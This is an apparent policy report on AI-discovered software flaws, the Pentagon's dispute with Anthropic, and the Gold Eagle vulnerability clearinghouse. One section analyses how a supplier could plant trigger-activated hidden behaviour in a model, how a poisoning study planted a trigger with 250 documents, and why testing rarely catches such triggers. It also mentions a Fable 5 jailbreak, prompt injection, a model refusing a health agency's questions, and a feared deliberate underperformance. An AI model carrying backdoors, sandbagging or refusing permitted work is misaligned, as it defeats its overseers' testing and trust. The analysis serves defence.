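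A comparison with human testers would also help. "Not in weeks" implies that a human team would have needed weeks, but nobody has said whether a human team tested the same systems with the same access. If a good team could also have found flaws in an afternoon, the result would mostly reflect the poor state of the systems.

The government could publish totals without helping an attacker much. For example, "working exploits on 12 of 14 systems, after a median of nine hours" (invented figures) would reveal no system's name and no flaw. Until the government publishes such totals, the official's narrower claim is safer to believe, since Warner's account also implies it. The claim is also unsurprising, because Mythos Preview found old flaws in public software that experts had checked for decades, and classified software has often had far fewer reviewers.

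### Three decades of postponed maintenance

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton runs the Pentagon's cyber defence command and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates many of its networks. In September 2026, he said the military had postponed network maintenance for three decades "to our potential peril", as DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) reported. He argued that the armed forces know whether a tank or a ship is ready to fight, but haven't treated networks and data as weapons that need the same care. He said they could no longer put off patches and operating system upgrades.

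Administrators probably delay patches partly because they trust the network's isolation. If outsiders can't reach a server, a flaw in it seems harmless, and an administrator with little time will patch something else. After ten years of such decisions, the network may have hundreds of known flaws behind one well-guarded entrance.

Some of those flaws are minor, and defenders used to concentrate on the critical ones. Stanton said this no longer works because AI can chain seemingly insignificant flaws together. For example, one flaw might reveal the name of a file, another might let any user read that file, and the file might contain a password. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. With n minor flaws, the number of groups of three is

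n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6

so 200 flaws give 1,313,400 groups. Most are useless, but no human team could examine them all. A model can discard the hopeless ones quickly and test the rest.

Administrators also have good reasons to fear patches. On 17 November 2026, the NSA's classified internal network, NSA Net, began to fail intermittently, and the agency sent most employees home that evening. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed maintenance affecting PHP, a programming language, and said the outage wasn't an attack. The article also mentions a vulnerability of unknown origin, so the maintenance may have been a patch. *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a possible link to a series of software upgrades.

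A source told Matishak that the NSA's national security work continued, and the agency has backup centres around the country. A unit in combat may have no backup. Stanton gave the example of an infantryman whose radio stops working during a fight because an AI agent changed a network setting, so Stanton won't allow agents on the network unless their operators understand what they are doing. Stanton suggested trying changes first on a digital twin, a working copy of the network. This would make faster patching safer, as long as someone keeps the copy up to date. Building a copy of a system with decades-old hardware may be a large project.

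### More flaws, or more flaws found?

Stanton also said that the number of zero-days had multiplied "by a factor of ten". The report of the speech gives no starting date, source or definition. Nobody can count all the zero-days that exist, so any such figure has to be a count of the ones that somebody has found. In a simple model, the number found in a year is

F = N × p

where N is the number of flaws that exist and p is the probability that someone finds a given flaw that year. If N is 10,000 and p is 1%, people find 100 flaws. If better tools raise p to 10%, they find 1,000, although the software is no worse than before.

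A large increase in p is the more plausible explanation. N can't easily grow tenfold in a year or two, because most of the software in use is older than that. The flaws that made Mythos Preview famous were 16 and 27 years old. N is probably growing somewhat too, because AI now writes a lot of new code, some of it with errors.

Public figures show smaller increases than Stanton's. The CVE catalogue gained roughly 20% more entries in 2025 than in 2024. In May 2026, the large organisations that Epoch AI followed published about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in Epoch's 2025 baseline. Stanton may have been counting unpublished findings or zero-days that attackers had used, or may just have meant "a lot more".

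The Pentagon could check by looking up when programmers wrote the faulty lines behind each new finding. If most of the lines date from before 2025, people are mainly discovering old flaws. That would be the better news, because the number of old flaws is finite and each correct patch reduces it. In the short run, though, the same tools raise p for attackers, so a network can become more dangerous to use even if its code doesn't change.

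### Running a commercial model on a secret network

The military wants to run such models on its own networks. In May 2026, Politico reported that Rudd had created a task force from Cyber Command and the NSA to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on "high-side" networks, the most highly classified ones. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, a Cyber Command officer leads the group and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, called the effort a necessity and expected the models to help with both defence and attack.

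Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" to a model can mean several things. An agency can send questions to a service that the company controls, run a copy inside a government system, or receive a model to test the security of classified networks. A fully isolated network needs its own copy, so somebody has to bring in the weights, check that nobody has altered them, and protect them from theft. The company cannot see how people use that copy, so the agency has to watch for misuse itself.

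The network also needs enough computing power. Anthropic hasn't published the size of Mythos, but a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would need at least eleven graphics chips with 192 gigabytes of memory apiece just to store its weights. Searching for flaws also takes many runs. A search that needs 1,000 runs of five hours each would take 250 hours, or more than ten days, at a site that can manage 20 runs at a time, and 25 hours at a site that can manage 200. Whether a model finds flaws "in hours" therefore depends partly on how many chips the owner has, since an isolated site can't rent more temporarily.

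Testing also takes time. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon needed months of security testing to approve an OpenAI product even for unclassified work. Open-weight models are roughly seven months behind the best ones. If approval for a classified network took seven months, the approved model would by then be about as good as one that any opponent could download. A June directive told national security agencies both to adopt AI faster and to guard the models and their data centres, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

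Cyber Command is building infrastructure to let its staff switch between models, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). This should shorten the wait if the command can approve the surrounding system once and then test only the new model. Each model still needs its own tests because models can respond differently to the same planted instruction.

The hardest part is deciding what the model may read and do. A model that searches for flaws needs source code and a way to run programs, but it rarely needs intelligence reports. Its owner can give it an account that opens only the relevant files, let it attack only a copy of the system, and require a person's approval for any action on the live network. In May, the NSA (2026) published guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data. These connections need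 tight limits because isolation doesn't prevent prompt injection.

The results need protection too, because a list of working exploits against classified systems would be one of the most valuable documents on the network. The agency should keep the list off the systems it describes and show each repair team only its own part.

### Protection before a patch exists

A model can find a flaw in an afternoon, but the owner may need months to repair it and can make it harder to reach in the meantime. Aaron Turner, also quoted by IANS, recommends "extreme isolation" for systems that are difficult to update. This means dividing a network into segments with guarded connections between them. On an undivided network of 1,000 computers, an intruder on one machine can try to attack the other 999. With 20 segments of 50, the intruder can directly reach only 49 and must get through a guarded connection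 to attack the rest.

Segments make it harder for commanders to see information from many sources on one screen, and every connection they ask for is another opening. The owner can reduce the risk by allowing only particular kinds of data through, such as position reports in a fixed format.

Limiting what each user and program can do also helps. Under zero trust, a system checks identity and permission for every request, even one from inside the network. The NSA (2026) announced guidance in the autumn on doing this for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. If an old device cannot perform these checks, the owner can put a newer device in front of it to do them.

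Sometimes an administrator can turn off the faulty feature. The OpenBSD flaw was in an optional part of TCP, and a firewall with that part switched off would have been safe from that attack, though a little slower on a bad connection. Administrators need to know exactly how a flaw works to find such a workaround, which is a reason to share details with them even before a patch is ready.

Monitoring is the last protection, and it is easier on isolated networks because their traffic tends to be more regular. The owner can also plant decoys, such as an administrator account that nobody uses. Decoys cause few false alarms because an attempt to log in to such an account is almost never harmless. If an attack takes hours, an alarm could give defenders time to disconnect the affected segment. The owner needs to put decoys where an attacker is likely to look, for example by leaving the decoy account's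 password in a file on the map server.

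## The Pentagon, the NSA and their dependence on Anthropic

The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a risk to national security when US agencies tried the company's Mythos model on classified systems. The dispute began with two restrictions in a contract and has led to two conflicting court rulings. It also involves a problem that would exist with any supplier, because a military that relies on somebody else's model can't inspect it fully and may suddenly lose access to it.

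### From a contract clause to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

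That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier should have a veto over the military.

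On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. Government lawyers later conceded that no law supported Hegseth's wider boycott.

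The designation relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Two days after the date on that memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

In court, the Justice Department described a more limited ban. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that, under this designation, contractors could still use Claude for non-military work. They could also use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon forbade this by other means. This leaves a large gap if the worry is sabotage, because a sabotaged model could insert flaws into that software.

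### Who was given Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview five weeks after the designation. On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing how to deploy the model in federal agencies. A few days later, sources told Axios that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and other parts of the department were already using it. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

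Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that Anthropic had briefed CISA, the civilian cyber agency, on what Mythos could do, but that CISA wasn't among the more than 40 organisations with access to the model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing Mythos. It's unclear whether Anthropic left CISA out or CISA was slow to ask. The Trump administration had spent the previous year cutting CISA's capacity.

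This was an odd way to divide access, because CISA's job is to get flaws fixed, while the NSA also has a use for unfixed ones.

The Pentagon's fears could have been sincere even though the NSA used Mythos, because an agency could reasonably search a copy of its network with a model it wouldn't trust inside a weapon. Michael's email is harder to reconcile with those fears, because it concerned the same contract that had supposedly revealed an unacceptable threat.

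### The June directive

On 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to keep all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

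The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company reviewed a demonstration that had identified a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify such an order, the government could issue one against almost any leading model.

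In their open letter of 14 June, the security experts similarly argued that other models could do the same work. If they were right, the directive did little to hinder attackers while taking a useful tool away from defenders. The government may have had secret evidence of something worse, but it hasn't published any.

Some of those defenders worked for the government. In *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June that parts of the agency had lost access to the model, though it may have kept earlier versions. The order was meant to keep the model from foreigners, but it had apparently also cut off American intelligence staff.

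By 27 June, the Commerce Department had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed offline (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). On 30 June the department lifted export controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to steps to limit abuse of Fable's cyber abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

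The date the NSA regained access to Mythos 5 isn't public. If the agency counted as a trusted defender, it could have regained access in late June. Otherwise, 1 July is the earliest likely date.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Section 3252 of title 10 dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41 is part of a 2018 law on government purchasing, and its definition of the risk covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". This broader definition may partly explain why the government did better under the second law.

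Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim about the first designation on 27 August. She found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for criticising it in public. The memo supported this finding, because Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

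Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. The Pentagon had to consider less intrusive measures, such as ending its purchases, and tell Congress why they wouldn't work, but it had only asserted that none were available. By the time of the California court's order, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, leaving distrust of the company as its only justification.

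The case under the 2018 law went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Its three judges also called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation, in an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But they declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

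At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that unpredictable AI and distrust of the supplier were reason enough to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They upheld the designation on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a security risk under the law, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. He also held that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

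Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", because arguing that it did would support the majority.

The two courts disagreed about the designations, but they applied different laws, so those rulings don't contradict each other. Their constitutional conclusions are harder to reconcile because both courts were judging largely the same events. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights, while the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution.

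On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

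The request was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, despite Lin's ruling on the other designation.

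### What a supplier can do to its own model

Whether a supplier's influence is dangerous depends largely on where the model runs. With a hosted service, the customer sends questions to computers that the supplier or a cloud company controls. If the customer instead holds a fixed copy of the model's weights, nobody changes them without the customer's agreement.

| What the supplier might do | Hosted service | Fixed copy |
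|---|---|---|
| Change the model in an update | Possible at any time | Possible only if the customer installs the update |
| Train the model to refuse some tasks | Possible | Possible before delivery |
| End the service | Possible at any time | Not possible, though a licence or support may end |
| Hide behaviour that a trigger sets off | Possible | Possible before delivery |

Michael's memo warned about the first and third of these in wartime. Anthropic's head of public-sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered in a sworn statement that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see the military's questions. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it before approving it. Ramasamy had an obvious interest in the answer, but the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

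The memo also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic added new data. A model with fixed weights doesn't change in this way, but it can become less useful because its training data contains nothing about weapons or military units that appeared later.

If parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 in the June shutdown because Anthropic switched it off, they must have been using a hosted service. If they had their own copy, someone in government must have told them to stop using it. Either way, the interruption began with a government order, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic would abandon the military during a war.

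A fixed copy of a model can still refuse requests, but refusals are fairly easy to find. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused to answer some of its questions. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to solve the problem. An agency that tests a model on its real work should notice such refusals before it depends on the model. A model that answers but does the job slightly badly would be harder to detect.

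Hidden behaviour is the most serious threat because a fixed copy gives no protection against it. If a fault appears at random in a share q of questions, then n test questions reveal it with probability

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

With 3,000 questions, testers have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one question in a thousand, but only a 0.3% chance if it affects one in a million. They will never see behaviour that depends on a trigger they don't try. They can't try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> three-token triggers, and checking 1,000 a second would take more than 30,000 years.

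The government presented no evidence to Lin that its tests would miss a weakness planted by Anthropic. That was enough reason to rule against the government, but it doesn't show that the tests are sufficient. In the poisoning experiment, Anthropic and its British partners found that 250 documents could plant a simple trigger, and a supplier controls all of the training data.

A supplier would still need a way to present the trigger on an isolated network. It could use a future date, the name of a place or a phrase in a public document that analysts were likely to load. But employees might expose the plan, and discovery would probably ruin the company.

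These risks apply to any supplier, not only Anthropic. A supplier can hide behaviour in a model, and an outsider may be able to poison the training data without the supplier knowing. Banning one company removes one possible source of tampering, but the replacement's model needs the same precautions.

### How much distrust should count

The government's best argument is that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on vital technology is an operational risk even if the supplier has no intention of sabotaging it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A company that sincerely believes a use is wrong might train its next model to do that task poorly, and would probably call this a safety measure.

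Contract terms also matter to a customer that obeys them, even if the supplier can't enforce them technically. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander under attack may not have time to call. On this view, elected officials and their appointees should decide, within the law, how to fight, and a company shouldn't add its own rules.

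Anthropic's best argument is that it stated its limits openly and offered to help move Claude off the Pentagon's systems. A saboteur would more likely have signed the contract and kept quiet. Anthropic also knows how its models fail, so the military should want to hear its warning that Claude isn't ready for autonomous weapons. If a supplier risks being blacklisted for such a warning, other companies may keep theirs to themselves.

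The government seems right that it shouldn't depend on a supplier whose conditions it can't accept. That is a reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. But the disagreement over conditions is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would secretly damage its own product, which is the kind of threat the supply-chain laws were mainly written for.

### What protection costs

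Holding its own copy of the model protects an agency best against a sudden shutdown, but the supplier has to agree to hand over the weights, and the agency has to run and guard them. The contract also needs to let the agency keep using the copy after a dispute, for example for another 12 months, to give it time to move to a different model.

Staying on one version of a model prevents unannounced changes, but it also preserves that version's weaknesses. If a newer version resists prompt injection better, an agency that refuses the update remains more exposed to those attacks, just as it would be to other attacks if it left software unpatched. The agency also misses improvements that its opponents may be able to use.

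Testing each update reduces this problem. The agency can give the old and new versions the same questions and have people examine the differences. If 3% of the answers to 10,000 questions differ in a way that matters, and each takes ten minutes to check, the review takes 50 hours. This would catch many accidental changes and new refusals, but it wouldn't reveal a trigger hidden in both versions.

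A second supplier helps if the first one withdraws. Suppose each has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

But an order like the June directive could affect both suppliers at once. If such an order also has a 2% chance of being issued each year, the chance of losing both suppliers rises to about 2.2%. Adding more suppliers would hardly lower that figure, but a copy on the agency's own computers might, if the order allowed the agency to keep using it.

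The second model also has to be good enough, and the agency must test it, train staff to use it and keep its tools working with it. The Pentagon already has other suppliers for ordinary work. In the spring of 2026, it had fewer options for finding and exploiting flaws because Mythos Preview was ahead of rival models. Those models have since caught up, so replacing Anthropic should now be easier.

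## The US clearinghouse for flaws found by AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5. The order asked AI companies to cooperate voluntarily and created a clearinghouse, a central office that collects reports of flaws found by AI and helps to get them fixed. The government launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse could prevent a lot of duplicated work and help people repair the most dangerous flaws first. But the order does little about the worst shortage, which is of people who can repair software.

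### What the order requires

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the White House's national cyber director. The clearinghouse is supposed to "deconflict" scanning, meaning keep participants from all searching the same program. It also has to find flaws, check that they are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, take part voluntarily.

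The order is vaguer about military systems. It gave the Pentagon and the committee that sets rules for national security systems 30 days to "prioritize" cyber defence by taking "appropriate and expeditious action". It also required CISA to issue directives to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including some of the most capable AI models.

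Another section deals with "covered frontier models", whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set by the director of the NSA in consultation with CISA and several White House officials. The government had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring these abilities. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train models specifically for the test, but also harder to predict which models the NSA will cover. A developer can ask whether a model will be covered while it is still in development.

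Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". If a company gave those partners a model 60 days before the public release, the government could have it 90 days before. Agencies could use the time to search their own software for flaws, but 30 days is less than the 43 days that organisations typically take to patch a flaw fully.

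The order states that nothing in its section on the scheme authorises mandatory licensing of AI models. But the government can still act under other laws, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic. Aspen Digital, part of a US policy institute, notes that OpenAI reportedly negotiated a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 models with the administration in late June. A developer might therefore join the voluntary scheme partly to avoid harsher government action.

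### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline for forming it. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. This is an unusual job for a finance ministry, but Cybersecurity Dive notes that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

The White House credited open-source groups and infrastructure companies with helping to build the system, but didn't name them. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, didn't specify which developers of open-source AI models were involved. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that an official did name Mythos as one of the models that would search for flaws. The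 Pentagon was helping to run the programme, although it had blacklisted Mythos's developer in March.

Reports arrive through VINCE, a website run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and sponsored by CISA. Anyone can report a flaw there, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains how to do so anonymously. CISA and the Treasury released the Gold Eagle software in August as an addition to VINCE. The software accepts AI-assisted reports, checks them and removes duplicates, which ExecutiveGov describes as a way to speed up initial sorting.

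A spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI then rank the remaining reports for CERT/CC, the institute's coordination centre. If the centre takes up a case, its staff contact the software's maintainer and arrange coordinated disclosure. At the launch, a White House official also described a team of government and industry engineers who would help rank and fix flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

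Distributors apparently hadn't shipped the developers' patch for Copy Fail by the time Theori announced the flaw. A clearinghouse could have given them time to prepare by quietly warning them in early April.

It's hard to tell what Gold Eagle has achieved. At the launch, the White House announced that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws, but its administrators were still working out how to share them without leaks. By 29 July, the government had published no guidance on how companies could take part, how it would protect their information or how it would rank flaws, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CISA's August fact sheet explained some of the process. None of these announcements gives the number of flaws received or patched.

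### Why the reports pile up

Microsoft's monthly patches give some idea of the volume. *Patch Tuesday February 2026* (Bicer, 2026) lists 55 fixes, and *Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Bicer, 2026) lists 570. This tenfold rise exaggerates the trend because February was well below the recent average. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026), which uses a different count, gives 622 for July, plus 427 in Chromium, the open-source software on which Microsoft's browser is based. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) gives a total of 418 for August.

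Microsoft can write hundreds of patches a month, though its customers still have to test and install them. Volunteers who maintain open-source software find it harder to keep up. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

A simple queue shows how quickly the work accumulates. Suppose, with invented figures, that people confirm 500 flaws a week and repair 200. If nothing is waiting at the start, the number waiting after t weeks is

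B = (500 − 200) × t

After 52 weeks, 15,600 flaws are waiting. If maintainers take the oldest first, a flaw that joins the queue then waits 78 weeks (15,600 / 200). Suppose one flaw in ten is dangerous and maintainers don't know which. Then about 1,560 of the waiting flaws are dangerous.

Removing duplicate reports helps if they take up maintainers' time. If a fifth of the 500 weekly reports are duplicates, and each takes as much time as a repair, removing them means that only 400 flaws a week join the queue and 10,400 are waiting after a year.

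Ranking changes which flaws are in the queue, but not how many. Suppose the ranking puts 100 flaws at the top each week, including 40 of the 50 dangerous ones. Maintainers repair those 100, then use their remaining time to repair another 100, picked at random from the other 400. On average, these will include a quarter of the ten dangerous flaws that the ranking missed. The other 7.5 stay in the queue each week, so after a year it holds 390 dangerous flaws.

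Automatic patching lets maintainers repair more. Assume that an AI system drafts every patch, that a person can review a draft in half the time a normal repair takes, and that 20% of the drafts are wrong, about the same share as for the better teams in DARPA's competition. When a draft is wrong, the person has to do the whole repair as well. The average time per flaw, as a share of a normal repair, is

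0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7

Maintainers can then repair 200 / 0.7, or about 286 flaws a week.

| Measure | Flaws waiting after a year | Dangerous flaws among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,600 | 1,560 |
| Removing duplicates | 10,400 | 1,040 |
| Ranking | 15,600 | 390 |
| AI-drafted patches, reviewed by people | 11,100 | 1,110 |
| All three | 5,900 | 150 |

Under these assumptions, ranking reduces danger the most, but the queue keeps growing even with all three measures. To stop that growth, maintainers would have to review a draft in 30% of the time a normal repair takes. They could then repair 400 flaws a week, as many as arrive once duplicates are removed.

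The rates would also change in practice. Discoveries might slow down as the old flaws run out, or speed up as models improve. A flaw leaves this queue when the maintainer releases a patch, but the patch then joins a queue of patches to install at each organisation that uses the software. If maintainers work faster, those queues get longer.

### CISA's three-day deadline

The government has already begun ranking flaws for its own agencies. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. One reason, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, was that AI increases the number of known flaws and leaves less time to repair them.

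HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reports that the directive cuts the time for a fix to three days and requires agencies to consider four criteria: how exposed the system is, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give them. The same flaw might therefore be urgent on a public web server but not on an internal test machine.

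Agencies had two weeks to fix Copy Fail under the earlier rules. In October, they had only days to fix flaws in the programming language PHP (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). Attackers were already exploiting the flaws and could use them to take over government web servers without a password, so the flaws would probably rank high on all four criteria.

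CISA only encourages private companies to do the same. But FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires suppliers of those services to adopt matching rules by 7 December.

A three-day deadline leaves little time to test a patch, though agencies gain some staff time by postponing fixes for other flaws. Postponing those fixes is also risky. Lieutenant General Stanton has warned that AI can chain minor flaws together, and a ranking that scores each flaw separately could put every flaw in such a chain near the bottom.

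Officials don't expect the situation to improve soon. Michael Duffy, the federal government's acting chief information security officer, told the Black Hat security conference in August that people were "piling up" flaws higher than ever before (Miller, 2026, *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*). Jonathon Ellison of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre blamed years of underinvestment. He expected AI to greatly improve threat detection eventually, after "a really, really rocky road".

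At the same conference, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). This is sensible when repairs are scarce, but it means accepting that some flaws will stay unrepaired for a long time.

### What the critics object to

In August, a month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists about Gold Eagle. Their most basic complaint was that it promised too much. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for handling reports of flaws, said researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like and reporting to maintainers directly. She thought a more realistic goal was for the government to stop its own agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

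The specialists disagreed about whether checking reports was still a problem. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, called this concern "probably a bit outdated" because companies had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Moussouris had written in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* in July that both checking and fixing were still largely human work. Anthropic's figures partly support both views. Outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, but they had examined only about a sixth of the candidates.

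Staffing is a more serious problem. Moussouris said that CERT/CC didn't have the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months for someone to read them. The institute said that automation and AI would do the first sorting. This should help with duplicates and obvious errors, but somebody still has to persuade a maintainer to act, agree on a publication date and answer questions.

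The executive order doesn't provide new money for this. Everything in it is subject to available funds, and its search for existing grants covers only projects that develop AI to detect flaws. More money for detection alone would add to the 500 flaws found each week in the example without increasing the 200 repairs.

Critics also objected to the Treasury's role. Moussouris argued that researchers and maintainers had spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and had working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Corridor, wanted the government to rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this role. CISA replied in its fact sheet that it was helping to run Gold Eagle. Since reports pass through VINCE, most researchers may hardly notice the Treasury's involvement, but an inexperienced department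 could still set the wrong priorities.

The critics also worried about keeping so many unpatched flaws in one place, because an intruder who copied the database could attack many programs at once. CISA's own record adds to this concern. According to Luta Security, the agency left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

The size of the prize depends on how long flaws stay in the database. When as many leave as arrive, the number stored is

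flaws arriving per week × average weeks stored

With 500 reports arriving each week, the database holds 5,000 if each stays ten weeks, but only 1,000 if each stays two. Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by deleting the technical details once a patch is out, and by not collecting more reports than its analysts can pass on. Some of this risk would exist without Gold Eagle, because Anthropic already has records of thousands of confirmed, unpatched flaws that a thief could try to steal instead.

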